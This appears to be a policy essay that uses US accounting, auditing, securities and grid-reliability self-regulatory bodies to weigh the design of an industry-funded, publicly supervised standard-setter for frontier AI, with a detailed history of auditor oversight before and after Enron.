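# Private standard-setters under public oversight as a model for frontier AI safety practice

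## What these bodies are and why one is proposed for frontier AI

In several US industries, a private body writes the rules that firms must follow, and a government agency has power over those rules. Accounting, auditing, securities broking and the running of the electricity grid all work this way or close to it. People have now proposed the same arrangement for frontier AI, the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether it would work there depends heavily on the body's design, and most of the evidence on that comes from the older industries.

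### The terms

A standard is a written description of how to do something properly, such as how a company should record a loss in its accounts or how a utility should keep trees away from its power lines. Many standards are voluntary, but a firm that doesn't follow a binding standard faces a legal penalty. A standard becomes binding only through some public act. For example, the federal statute on grid reliability defines a "reliability standard" as a requirement that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved, so what the private body drafts is only a proposal until FERC approves it.

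A private standard-setter is a body outside government that writes the standards an industry has to meet. Its oversight authority is the public agency with legal power over it. The authority may be able to approve a rule so that it takes effect, remand it (send it back for more work), amend its text, or replace it with a rule of its own. It may also have a backstop power, which lets it write or enforce a rule itself when the private body fails to.

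A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under an oversight authority. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every US brokerage firm must join and which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. People also use "self-regulation" for looser arrangements, such as a trade association's code of conduct. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, distinguishes SROs from these by their statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes nearly all the leading AI developers, has none of these features, so it is not an SRO, although Thomas thinks it could become one.

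Good practice means the safeguards that people expect of a competent developer and that a court or regulator uses to judge its conduct. It is vaguer than a standard because it does not have to be written down.

The remaining danger is capture, which critics of these bodies raise most often. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Under this definition, someone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry meant to cause the shift and plausibly caused a good part of it. A rule that suits the firms it governs is not enough evidence, because the rule may suit everyone or the regulator may have made a mistake. Carpenter and Moss accept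 that this standard may miss some real cases, but they think it is more common to see capture where there is none.

The public interest is hard to identify. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This helps in judging a private standard-setter, which usually has a founding law with a stated purpose. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves the public better off than with none, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or entirely replacing both it and its agency. Weak capture is probably the more useful concern when designing a new body, because design changes can reduce it.

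### Four tasks and four bodies

Any system for regulating an industry must assign four tasks: writing the rules, checking whether firms comply, punishing breaches, and supervising whoever does these things. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, with which Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate auditors, covers each task in a separate section. Section 103 covers auditing standards, section 104 covers inspections of accounting firms, section 105 covers investigations and discipline, and section 107 covers the SEC's oversight of the board.

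The phrase "the industry regulates itself" can describe quite different divisions of labor. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes accounting standards but does not inspect companies or fine them. FINRA writes rules, examines and investigates its members, and can fine, suspend or bar them. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The PCAOB also writes rules, conducts inspections and imposes discipline, and the SEC may cancel, reduce or increase its penalties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid and penalizes violations, but a penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC files notice of it with FERC. FERC can also penalize a utility directly.

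| | FASB | FINRA | PCAOB | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A full-time board, whose members the trustees of a private foundation appoint | FINRA, an organization of broker-dealers with a board of industry and public governors | The PCAOB's board | NERC, partly on proposals from regional bodies |
| Whom the rules bind | Companies that file financial statements with the SEC | Broker-dealers (more than 3,000 firms) and their registered representatives | Accounting firms registered with the PCAOB, and their associated persons | All users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system |
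| Who pays | Companies that issue securities, through a support fee | The securities industry, through fees | Companies that issue securities and broker-dealers, through support fees | End users of electricity, through dues and charges |
| What the public authority may do to a rule | SEC: no approval of each standard, but it may direct otherwise or replace a standard with its own | SEC: approve or amend | SEC: approve (before the rule takes effect) or amend | FERC: approve or remand; order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter |
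| Founding law and year | SEC recognition, 1973; statutory criteria in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Securities Exchange Act, section 15A, added 1938 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Federal Power Act, section 215, added 2005 |

Of the bodies in the table, FASB has the loosest public supervision on paper. Its standards do not need the SEC's approval. In a policy statement, the SEC (2003) recognized them as "generally accepted" for the purposes of securities law, which obliges companies to follow them "unless the Commission directs otherwise". The SEC wrote that it had rarely declined to accept a FASB standard and that its staff did not dictate the outcome of particular projects. It also noted that the law leaves its own authority to set accounting standards intact, so FASB knows that the SEC could displace it.

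FINRA and the PCAOB are more tightly controlled, and in much the same way. The U.S. Code's *Commission oversight of the Board* applies to the PCAOB the procedures for a "registered securities association", a legal category that includes FINRA and has been in the Code since 1938. Under those procedures, the SEC can delete parts of a rule or add to it. But the PCAOB is not made up of auditors the way FINRA is made up of brokers, and its legal status is half public.

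FERC has more limited power over a standard's text. If it disapproves of a standard, it must send it back to NERC, and while NERC is drafting, FERC can only specify the matter a new standard must address. The statute also requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on a standard's effect on competition. How far FERC may go in prescribing changes is disputed, and *When should the FERC defer to the NERC*, an article in the *Energy Law Journal*, discusses a conflict between the two bodies over this question.

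None of the four bodies has to rely on donations. FASB receives a support fee, a charge set by law to fund a standard-setter. Under the U.S. Code's *Accounting standards* and the funding section that follows it, each company's share of that fee depends on its share of total stock-market value, so a company cannot pay less because it dislikes a standard. The SEC also approves the PCAOB's budget. Thomas puts FINRA's budget at about $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's.

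### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Laws often require firms to follow good practice or the state of the art without defining these terms. This causes little trouble in an established profession, because courts can consult textbooks, professional codes and standards that someone other than the defendant wrote. In a new industry, courts may have only what the leading firms have written about themselves, in which case those firms set the standard by which courts judge them.

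One example is California's SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

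Much less of the law concerns what a developer must do about the risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors and the security of the model's weights (numerical parameters that make up a trained model). But the developer chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. If it fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer must cover all ten subjects to comply with the law, but it can make compliance much easier by promising little under each.

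One of the ten subjects is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law requires a developer only to describe its approach. The press release in which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announced the signing (2025) describes a stronger duty, to explain how the company "has incorporated" such standards. Neither version names a standard or requires anyone to adopt one. The legislature's findings indicate that industry-consensus best practices come from the developers themselves, since the major ones had voluntarily made writing and publishing frameworks "an industry best practice" before the law existed. The same finding adds that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so the legislature made reporting mandatory, though it did not prescribe the content.

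Because part of the penalty depends on how far a developer's conduct falls short of its promises, a developer with a strict framework carries more legal risk than one with a lax framework. No official has to approve a framework before it takes effect, and a developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Competition can give developers a reason to weaken their frameworks. Thomas cites Anthropic, which by April 2026 had dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

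An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The enacted text contains no such requirement. Audits alone would not have closed the gap, because the auditors would have assessed compliance with safety protocols that the developers themselves wrote.

None of this amounts to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The legislature's stated aim was more transparency, and published frameworks serve that aim. SB 53 also sets some requirements that don't depend on the developers' own documents. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report certain serious dangers. But the law lacks a common standard for the safeguards themselves, and a body with the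 job of writing one. The yearly review it requires from the state's Department of Technology concerns which models and companies the law should cover, not what their frameworks should contain.

A government agency could write that common standard. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called instead for an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA and supervised by the federal government. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a similar body reporting to the SEC (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

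Thomas argues for such a body himself, and he concedes that the proposals have so far left out most of the institutional detail. Someone who had to fill it in would face these choices, roughly in this order, since each one narrows those after it:

1. Which of the four tasks the industry may keep. A body that only writes standards needs different safeguards from one that also inspects and punishes.
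2. What the oversight authority may do to the text of a standard: approve it, remand it, amend it, replace it, or some combination.
3. Who sits on the board, who votes and who pays. This includes the question of which developers count as members, and established firms have an interest in drawing that boundary to their own advantage.
4. Who checks whether firms comply, with what access, and against whose standard.
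5. How the oversight authority stays able to use its backstop power, and willing to. It needs staff who understand the technology, and it needs a reason to act before an accident forces it to.
6. How to keep the whole arrangement lawful. In the United States the main constraint is the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that private bodies may not wield government power unless a public authority supervises them.

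## Deciding which tasks the industry may keep: auditing before and after Enron

An audit is an outside accounting firm's check of a company's financial statements, and US federal law requires one of companies that sell shares to the public. Before 2002, the auditing profession carried out all four regulatory tasks itself or paid for the body that did. The accountants' national association wrote the standards for audits and disciplined its members, accounting firms reviewed one another, and a board funded by the firms' dues supervised the program. After the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, Congress took most of these tasks away from the profession. Someone deciding which tasks to leave with the AI industry can therefore compare two ways of regulating the same firms doing the same work.

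### How auditors regulated themselves

In 1977, after the Penn Central railroad had gone bankrupt and other companies had bribed foreign officials, a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether auditors needed government regulation. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) responded that year by setting up a voluntary program in consultation with the SEC. Bowsher, the last chairman of the board that supervised the program, told senators in March 2002 that the AICPA had created it as an alternative to legislation.

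Firms that audited public companies joined the SEC Practice Section, which was part of the AICPA, not the SEC. Its roughly 1,200 member firms audited some 17,000 companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Every three years, each member hired another accounting firm to examine its quality controls, a process called "peer review". A separate committee looked into lawsuits that accused a member of a failed audit, and it could refer individual accountants to the AICPA's ethics division. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board wrote the standards. Eight of its 15 members came from the eight largest firms, five from smaller firms, one from a university and one from government.

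The Public Oversight Board was meant to represent the public. Its five members included a former SEC commissioner and a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and it could appoint its own members and set its own budget. But it could only monitor and comment. It could not fine a firm or make one hand over documents, and dues from the SEC Practice Section's members funded it. John Burton, a former SEC chief accountant, warned Congress in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching". He also doubted that a part-time board could replace regulation by statute.

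The program did some good. Bowsher credited the early peer reviews with substantive improvements in firms' quality controls. Between 1978 and mid-2001, the committee in charge of peer review required firms 137 times to bring in an outside consultant to check their work. The Oversight Board said that the profession was responsive to it for years. Serious trouble began when the Board tried to do something that some of the largest firms did not want.

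### The firms refuse to pay for a review

In December 1999, the SEC's chief accountant asked the Oversight Board to examine whether firms were obeying the rules on auditor independence. These rules restrict an auditor's ties to the companies it audits, such as investments its partners hold in them. The board agreed. Two weeks later, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the five largest firms, had found more than 8,000 violations of varying seriousness. People began to ask whether the other large firms had the same problem.

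On May 3, 2000, the SEC Practice Section told the Oversight Board that it would not pay for the reviews, and the work stopped. The Oversight Board had the right to set its own budget, but the firms could refuse to fund any item they disliked. Melvin Laird, a former Secretary of Defense and the board's longest-serving member, called the refusal the worst incident in his 17 years there.

In June 2000, the SEC and the five largest firms agreed on narrower reviews, which the Oversight Board would still conduct. The Board began preparing that November and asked the firms for documents in July 2001. By mid-January 2002, it still had not received them, and the firms had not signed a confidentiality agreement. Several of the five had supported the Board during these years, but the program was voluntary, so the Board could not compel the others to cooperate.

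The Oversight Board had also spent more than a year, until February 2001, negotiating a charter to strengthen its independence. The AICPA and the large firms wanted a limit on its funding, and the charter set an initial ceiling of $5.2 million. For many months they also opposed giving the Oversight Board a say over who chaired the Auditing Standards Board, but the final charter gave it oversight of that body. Until then, no independent organization had overseen how the profession wrote its auditing standards.

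### A clean review for Enron's auditor

Arthur Andersen, another of the five largest firms, audited Enron, mainly from its Houston office. In the autumn of 2001, Deloitte & Touche was finishing its peer review of Andersen. Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings, Enron announced it would restate its accounts for the previous four years and the first half of 2001. Plaintiffs in lawsuits soon accused Andersen of deficient audits.

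Deloitte extended its review to a sample of the Houston office's other audits and to Andersen's policies and training on the subjects of the restatement, such as energy trading contracts and special purpose entities (separate legal entities that a company can use to keep debts off its own books). It did not examine the Enron audits, because the profession's peer review rules typically excluded any audit that was the subject of a pending lawsuit. Deloitte presented its results to Andersen's management in December 2001. Its report was "unmodified", meaning that it gave a favorable opinion without qualification.

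The Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours supervising this review, visited most of the offices that Deloitte visited, and agreed with the result. An unmodified report was an opinion on a firm's quality controls as a whole, not on any single audit. But excluding audits in litigation meant that reviewers were likely to miss the worst ones, since those are the ones people sue over. The supervision did not help, because the staff were checking that Deloitte followed a procedure that had this gap. PwC also got an unmodified report from a peer review in 2000, the year the SEC announced the firm's 8,000 violations.

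Lawsuits also delayed discipline, because the AICPA's ethics division postponed its investigation of an accountant until all litigation had ended, often several years later. The committee that looked into alleged audit failures did not meet the auditors and only occasionally saw their working papers. It still found signs of fraud by management in 65 of 177 cases that it summarized, and in 34 of those 65 it questioned whether the auditors had done enough. The harshest penalty the AICPA could impose was expulsion from membership, but according to a member of one of its ethics subcommittees, it more typically ordered extra training classes.

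### The Oversight Board dissolves itself

Between December 4, 2001 and January 17, 2002, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt met privately with the heads of the five largest firms to discuss a new way to regulate auditors. The Oversight Board asked twice to take part, and the profession's representatives assured it that it would have a say, but it never did. A few hours before Pitt announced his plan on January 17, the AICPA's president told Bowsher that the new structure would not include the Oversight Board. Pitt proposed a privately funded body with mostly public members. GAO (2002), the audit agency of Congress, reported that the SEC announced no further details.

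On January 20, 2002, the Oversight Board's members voted unanimously to disband, and the board ceased to exist on May 1. They thought continuing would mislead the public into believing someone was effectively overseeing the profession, and they compared their decision to an auditor resigning from a client it can no longer properly audit.

Most of this comes from the Oversight Board, whose members had reason to blame others. In its proposal for reform later that year, the SEC listed the Oversight Board's "ineffectiveness" among the defects of the old system. Both accounts could be right. The Oversight Board's final report includes a white paper that calls for an end to peer review among the large firms and criticizes the auditing standards as too vague. Elsewhere, the report concludes that peer review was still improving audits and that the Auditing Standards Board "operated effectively in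 2001". With so little power, the Oversight Board may have got used to judging whether the program ran as designed and paid less attention to whether the design was good.

The SEC shares the blame. It settled for narrower reviews after the firms withheld funding, and then discussed the new regulator privately with the firms it would govern.

### What Congress changed

Voluntary oversight still had respectable support shortly before Enron collapsed. *The Public Oversight Board* (2000), published in the Journal of Accountancy that September, argued for leaving the board free of statutory controls. Even the panel of experts that had recommended strengthening the board in August did not think Congress was likely to create a statutory regulator. After Enron, members of Congress and others proposed several competing plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Auditor Oversight* found that all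 of them would take control and funding of oversight away from the industry and give non-accountants a majority on the new governing board. GAO (2002) wanted a new federal agency, but Congress chose a private nonprofit corporation, the PCAOB, and put it under the SEC.

The table sets each main feature of Title I of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as the U.S. Congress enacted it, beside the weakness it addressed.

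| Feature | Weakness before 2002 | Under Title I |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Firms joined voluntarily and could withhold documents | A firm must register with the PCAOB to audit public companies, and must agree to requests for documents and testimony |
| Standard-setting | The largest firms supplied a majority of the Auditing Standards Board | The PCAOB writes auditing standards or adopts them from others |
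| Inspection | Firms reviewed one another and skipped audits in litigation | PCAOB staff inspect firms and choose which audits to examine, including those in litigation |
| Discipline | Cases waited for lawsuits to end, investigators had no power to compel evidence, and penalties were weak | The PCAOB can demand evidence from firms and fine, suspend or bar firms and individuals |
| Appointment | The Oversight Board appointed its own members and had no public mandate | The SEC appoints five full-time members, after consulting the Federal Reserve and the Treasury |
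| Limit on accountants | Practicing auditors dominated the writing of standards | Exactly two of the five members are current or former certified public accountants |
| Approval of rules | The profession issued auditing standards through its own association | A rule generally needs the SEC's approval, after public comment |
| Approval of budget | The firms could refuse to fund work they disliked | The SEC approves the budget, and a support fee pays for most of it |

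Most of the PCAOB's power over firms comes from registration. The Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), a report on the Senate's version of the bill, calls it the "linchpin of the Board's authority". An unregistered firm cannot lawfully audit a public company, so a firm that refuses to cooperate risks losing all of that work. Each firm must also get its partners and employees to agree to cooperate. Under the earlier voluntary program, the large firms had held up a request for documents for six months without penalty.

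The delays in discipline needed a different remedy. Firms had a practical reason to withhold evidence from the profession's investigators, because people suing the firms might later obtain it. Title I therefore makes evidence the PCAOB gathers in an investigation confidential and protects it from use in private lawsuits, unless it comes out in a public proceeding. This removed the main argument for waiting until litigation was over.

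Confidentiality also limits what the public learns from inspections. When inspectors criticize a firm's quality controls, the PCAOB does not publish the criticism if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. The Oversight Board had wanted public disciplinary hearings and detailed public reports on the firms. Congress accepted more secrecy, apparently to get faster cooperation and give firms a reason to correct their faults.

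Congress limited the number of accountants on the PCAOB partly because the profession had been writing the auditing standards. Senator Mike Enzi objected that auditing standards are technical and that a board with a majority of non-accountants should not set them. The committee adopted several of his suggestions. Two seats must go to accountants, which an earlier draft had only allowed, and professional groups may propose standards for the PCAOB to adopt. The PCAOB can also convene advisory groups of auditors and other experts. Auditors can therefore supply much of the drafting and expertise, but people from outside the profession hold most of the votes.

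If the chair is one of the two accountants, that person must not have been a practicing accountant in the previous five years, according to a summary by the law firm Blank Rome. The restriction is mild. Bowsher was a partner at Andersen until 1981, so two decades later the rule would not have kept him from chairing a board that oversaw Andersen's review. Nothing in the record suggests that his old job affected the outcome; the clean report followed from rules that would have limited any reviewer.

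Being appointed by the SEC gave the new board a public mandate but also made it depend on the SEC. The Oversight Board had proposed a more independent board. The heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would jointly choose the chair, and the four of them would then choose the other members. Only a two-thirds vote of the board could remove anyone. Congress instead let the SEC appoint all the members and remove them for cause. This works well if the SEC is independent of the industry, but the meetings of January 2002 had shown that the SEC could reach an understanding with the firms without consulting the body that represented the public. The requirement to publish proposed rules for comment gives some protection, since it makes private deals over a rule harder to hide.

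The change was more about who controlled the money than how much was spent. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the PCAOB and the accounting standard-setter would cost about $80 million a year. The SEC and the industry told the office that the required oversight would cost about as much as the industry already spent voluntarily.

Congress let the profession keep some tasks. The PCAOB initially had authority only over audits of public companies, so the AICPA could continue to write standards for audits of private ones. Firms still inspect their own work, and the PCAOB reviews those inspections along with individual audits. The lesson for frontier AI is that developers can propose standards and check themselves without much danger, provided that another body decides which standards bind them, can examine any part of their work, and has funding that doesn't depend on their consent.

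### Why accounting standards stayed with FASB

Congress moved auditing standards to the PCAOB and left accounting standards with FASB, against the Oversight Board's advice. The white paper had proposed putting both under one new institute. It argued that guaranteed funding would protect FASB from outside pressure. It also quoted a former SEC chief accountant, who argued that a single organization could quickly correct a standard when a disciplinary case exposed a flaw in it.

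Until 1973, AICPA committees made up mostly of practicing auditors wrote accounting standards. Responsibility then passed to FASB, which had no ties to auditors or to the companies that prepare accounts. Auditing standards went through no similar separation. As late as 2001, partners of the largest firms were helping to write the rules that determined how much work their own firms had to do and whether an audit had been negligent.

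The Senate Banking Committee saw FASB's problem mainly as its funding. FASB relied partly on contributions from accounting firms and companies that had to follow its rules, and witnesses feared that these donors could influence it. The committee chose to fund FASB through a support fee instead. It also required an accounting standard-setter to follow certain procedures, such as majority voting and prompt consideration of changes, for the SEC to recognize it. These reforms addressed donors' influence without restructuring FASB, whose members were already separate from the industry.

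There was also a fear of politicians writing accounting rules. Senator Phil Gramm, who voted against the bill in committee, thought even a bad standard from an independent board was better than a good one from Congress. He wanted reliable funding for FASB and no government role in setting its standards. Both the bill's supporters and one of its main opponents could therefore accept keeping FASB.

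If the people drafting a new AI body's standards work for firms that will have to follow them, as they did on the old Auditing Standards Board, secure funding alone won't remove the conflict of interest.

### The profession's standards under the new board

The Act allowed the PCAOB to leave much of the drafting of standards to the profession, subject to the board's approval. In April 2003 the board voted to write the standards itself, with help from an advisory panel on which accounting professionals would hold no more than a third of the seats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watchdog Board to Set Audit Rules*. The newspaper described this as effectively ending the industry's long tradition of policing itself.

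The standards themselves changed much more slowly. Auditors could not stop work while a new board wrote a full set of standards, and the PCAOB had only 270 days from the Act's passage to show the SEC that it was ready to operate. Congress had therefore allowed the board to adopt the profession's existing standards during the transition, with the SEC's approval. In the same month as its vote, the PCAOB adopted the AICPA's auditing standards as "interim" standards. About a year earlier, the Oversight Board had criticized those standards as too vague.

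The PCAOB replaced some of the interim standards within a few years, but many stayed in force for two decades. It didn't adopt replacements for those on an auditor's general responsibilities and on firms' quality control until May 2024. Some of the old standards may have been adequate, and new ones take time to write, so the delay doesn't prove that the auditors had captured the board. But it does show that temporary standards can last a long time when nothing forces anyone to replace them. From 2003 the PCAOB could inspect firms independently, but it judged many parts of an audit against rules that the profession had written.

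A body for frontier AI would probably also have to start from the industry's texts, since the developers' own frameworks contain much of the detail on current safeguards. These frameworks would be a worse starting point than the AICPA's standards, which applied to every auditor, because each AI developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. If the new body made each framework binding on the developer that wrote it, it would add little to what SB 53 already does. If it adopted only the provisions that all the frameworks share, no developer would have to change anything. If it adopted one company's framework for everyone, it would favor that company, which would already comply.

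One remedy is for the founding law to give every interim standard an expiry date and to provide that, if no replacement is ready by then, a stricter default from the oversight authority takes effect. Developers would then want the new standard finished on time. Without the default, they could escape a standard by slowing the drafting until it lapsed. The body should also start with the provisions where developers gain most from a lenient text, such as the point at which a model counts as dangerous, because developers have the least reason to ask for those to be replaced.

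## Giving the public authority power over the text of the standards

A stricter default for an expired standard works only if the oversight authority has the power to write it. The SEC can replace an accounting standard or rewrite a FINRA rule. FERC can repeatedly reject a grid standard but cannot issue its own. The history of accounting gives some reason to doubt that more public power means less capture. Companies that disliked an accounting standard repeatedly asked the SEC or Congress to overrule the standard-setter, and they often succeeded.

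### Recognition: the SEC and FASB

Under section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the SEC "may recognize" a private body's accounting principles as generally accepted if the body meets certain conditions. The body must have the funding and procedures the Act prescribes, and most of its trustees must have had no tie to an accounting firm for at least two years. The SEC does not have to recognize any body. Under section 108(c), the Act does not "impair or limit" the SEC's authority to establish accounting standards itself.

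A FASB standard needs no approval, so the SEC has to act to stop one. Much of its influence comes earlier. In its 2003 policy statement, the SEC asked for notice before anyone joined FASB or its board of trustees, so that it could give its views on the candidate. It also expected FASB to take up issues that SEC staff referred to it, and to explain promptly if it declined. The SEC noted in a footnote that the law does not limit how many private bodies it may recognize, so FASB has no legal monopoly.

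Section 108 lists no steps that the SEC must take before it declines to accept a standard. The SEC issued the 2003 statement without public notice and comment, on the ground that it was a policy statement, not a rule. This informality lets the SEC and FASB settle most matters by talking. It also means section 108 puts few obstacles in the way of companies that want the SEC to change its mind.

### Approval and amendment: the SEC and FINRA

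The SEC originally had less control over the securities industry's own regulators than it has now. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, early SEC chairman William O. Douglas said the stock exchanges would lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun behind the door, hoping never to use it. In 1975 Congress expanded the SEC's power over the exchanges' rules after seeing gaps in their performance.

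The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* currently gives the SEC the power to approve these organizations' rules and a separate power to amend them.

FINRA starts the approval process by filing a proposed rule with a statement of its purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal, takes comments, and has 45 days to approve it, disapprove it or open formal proceedings. It can extend that period by 45 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws, so it cannot reject one merely because a stricter rule would be better. If it misses a deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

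This default stops the agency from blocking a rule by failing to act on it. But it also lets a weak rule through when the agency is short of staff or attention, and an AI regulator might often be short of both.

Some changes, including fees and interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend a change and begin a review. If an AI standard required certain tests before "deployment", an interpretation that excluded a developer's internal use of a model would exempt some of the riskiest uses without changing the standard's text. A founding law for an AI body should probably require prior approval for any interpretation that narrows a safeguard.

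Even if FINRA files nothing, the SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules to make them fair, bring them into line with the securities laws, or further those laws' purposes. It must first publish the exact text it proposes and its reasons. Anyone interested can then comment in writing or in person, and the SEC must keep a transcript of the spoken comments. When it adopts the amendment, it must state the facts it relied on and explain its conclusions on any disputed ones. The amendment then counts as FINRA's own rule, and FINRA must enforce it.

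Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses this power. The power is still useful, since FINRA presumably drafts its rules knowing that the SEC could exercise it, but it is hard to measure how much stricter the rules are as a result.

### Approval and remand: FERC and NERC

Under the U.S. Code, FERC may approve a standard that it finds just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. If it disapproves any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC and cannot rewrite it. It may order NERC to submit a standard that "addresses a specific matter".

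In some ways FERC is better placed than the SEC. Its public-interest test gives it more room to refuse a weak rule than the SEC's test of consistency with existing law. Section 215 also sets no deadline after which a proposal takes effect automatically, so the old standard stays in force if FERC does nothing.

FERC has difficulty when it wants a rule that the industry doesn't want. Suppose it decides that utilities are letting trees grow too close to power lines, and that no standard covers the problem. It can order NERC to submit one. NERC's procedures must provide for public comment and a "balance of interests", so utilities have a say in the draft. If the draft is too weak, FERC can only send it back. The law allows penalties only for violating a standard, so neither body can fine a utility for its trees until FERC approves one, and the utilities lose nothing by delay.

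FERC could try to shorten this by telling NERC exactly how far from the lines the trees must be, but it is disputed whether the law allows that. FERC's power to order a standard on a "specific matter" would mean little if it could name only the subject, but dictating every number would let it largely avoid the rule against rewriting standards. *When should the FERC defer to the NERC* connects this question to FERC's duty to respect NERC's technical expertise, since FERC defers little when it prescribes the answer.

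Thomas slightly overstates the limits on FERC in writing that it cannot impose consequences when NERC responds inadequately. FERC may take "such action as is necessary or appropriate" against NERC to make it comply with an order. It may also propose changes to NERC's rules, apparently including its procedures for developing standards. If the drafters deadlocked, FERC could try to change the procedure that had allowed it. But this is a slow way to get a standard, and even then section 215 contains no provision for FERC to issue its own text.

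Writers on the grid disagree about how well the arrangement has worked. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) presents it as a novel use of the industry's expertise under significant federal oversight, which has moved away from rigid rules over 20 years. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) accepts that self-regulation was good enough when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the power system, but argues that NERC is failing to adopt the new approaches to reliability that a grid running largely on intermittent renewable energy needs. If this is right, it should worry anyone designing an AI body, because AI changes much faster than the grid, and a regulator that can only send drafts back can do little when the industry hasn't drafted the standard it needs.

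| | SEC over FASB | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the authority does nothing | The standard takes effect | Most proposed rules take effect when the deadline passes | The proposed standard does not take effect |
| Test for a new rule | None for each standard; the SEC judges the body as a whole | Consistency with the securities laws | Just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest |
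| How the authority gets a rule on a new subject | It refers the issue to FASB or writes the rule | It adds the rule to FINRA's | It orders NERC to submit one |
| Can it issue its own text? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps the founding law requires before it does so | None in section 108 | Published text and reasons, written and oral comment, findings on disputed facts | Does not apply |

### The investment tax credit

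The SEC's power to overrule accountants got its first serious political test in 1962. To encourage investment, the Kennedy administration had sponsored a tax credit for companies that bought new machinery. Accountants had to decide when the credit should appear in a company's profits. Suppose a company received a $700,000 credit on a machine that would last ten years. Under the "flow-through" method it would add the whole $700,000 to its profit in the first year, while under the "deferral" method it would add about $70,000 a year for ten years.

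The Accounting Principles Board, the AICPA committee that wrote accounting standards before FASB, chose deferral in December 1962. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*, board members from four of the eight largest accounting firms dissented, and three of them announced that their firms would not follow the standard. Companies and government officials complained that the credit would encourage less investment if it couldn't raise profits immediately. In January 1963, the SEC announced that it would accept either method.

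The board gave in and accepted flow-through in March 1964. One member, Leonard Spacek, protested that neither the board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for investors. The board tried again when the credit returned in 1967 and 1971, but failed both times. Congress ended the argument in the Revenue Act of 1971, which provided that no company had to use a particular method of accounting for the credit in reports to a federal agency.

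Companies that bought equipment gained from this because they could report higher profits sooner, while investors lost some ability to compare companies. Capture by industry only partly explains the decision, because the administration also had a public purpose and Congress had voted for the credit to promote investment. The SEC gave up a uniform accounting rule partly for the sake of economic policy, which is a bad way to write accounting rules.

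The board was also already weak, as three of the largest firms were openly refusing to obey it. In *SEC preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965*, Zeff (2007) describes how the SEC overrode it again on a narrower tax question. Zeff (2021), in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*, writes that the SEC intervened actively in the decades when the private standard-setter was a part-time body with a small staff. An AI body with few staff could expect similar intervention from its supervisor.

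### Oil and gas

FASB replaced the old board in 1973. It had full-time members and more independence, but the SEC overruled it within five years. In 1975 Congress wanted reliable figures on domestic energy, so it told the SEC to ensure that oil and gas producers followed proper accounting practices. Under the U.S. Code section *Accounting practices*, the SEC could write the rules itself or rely on FASB's.

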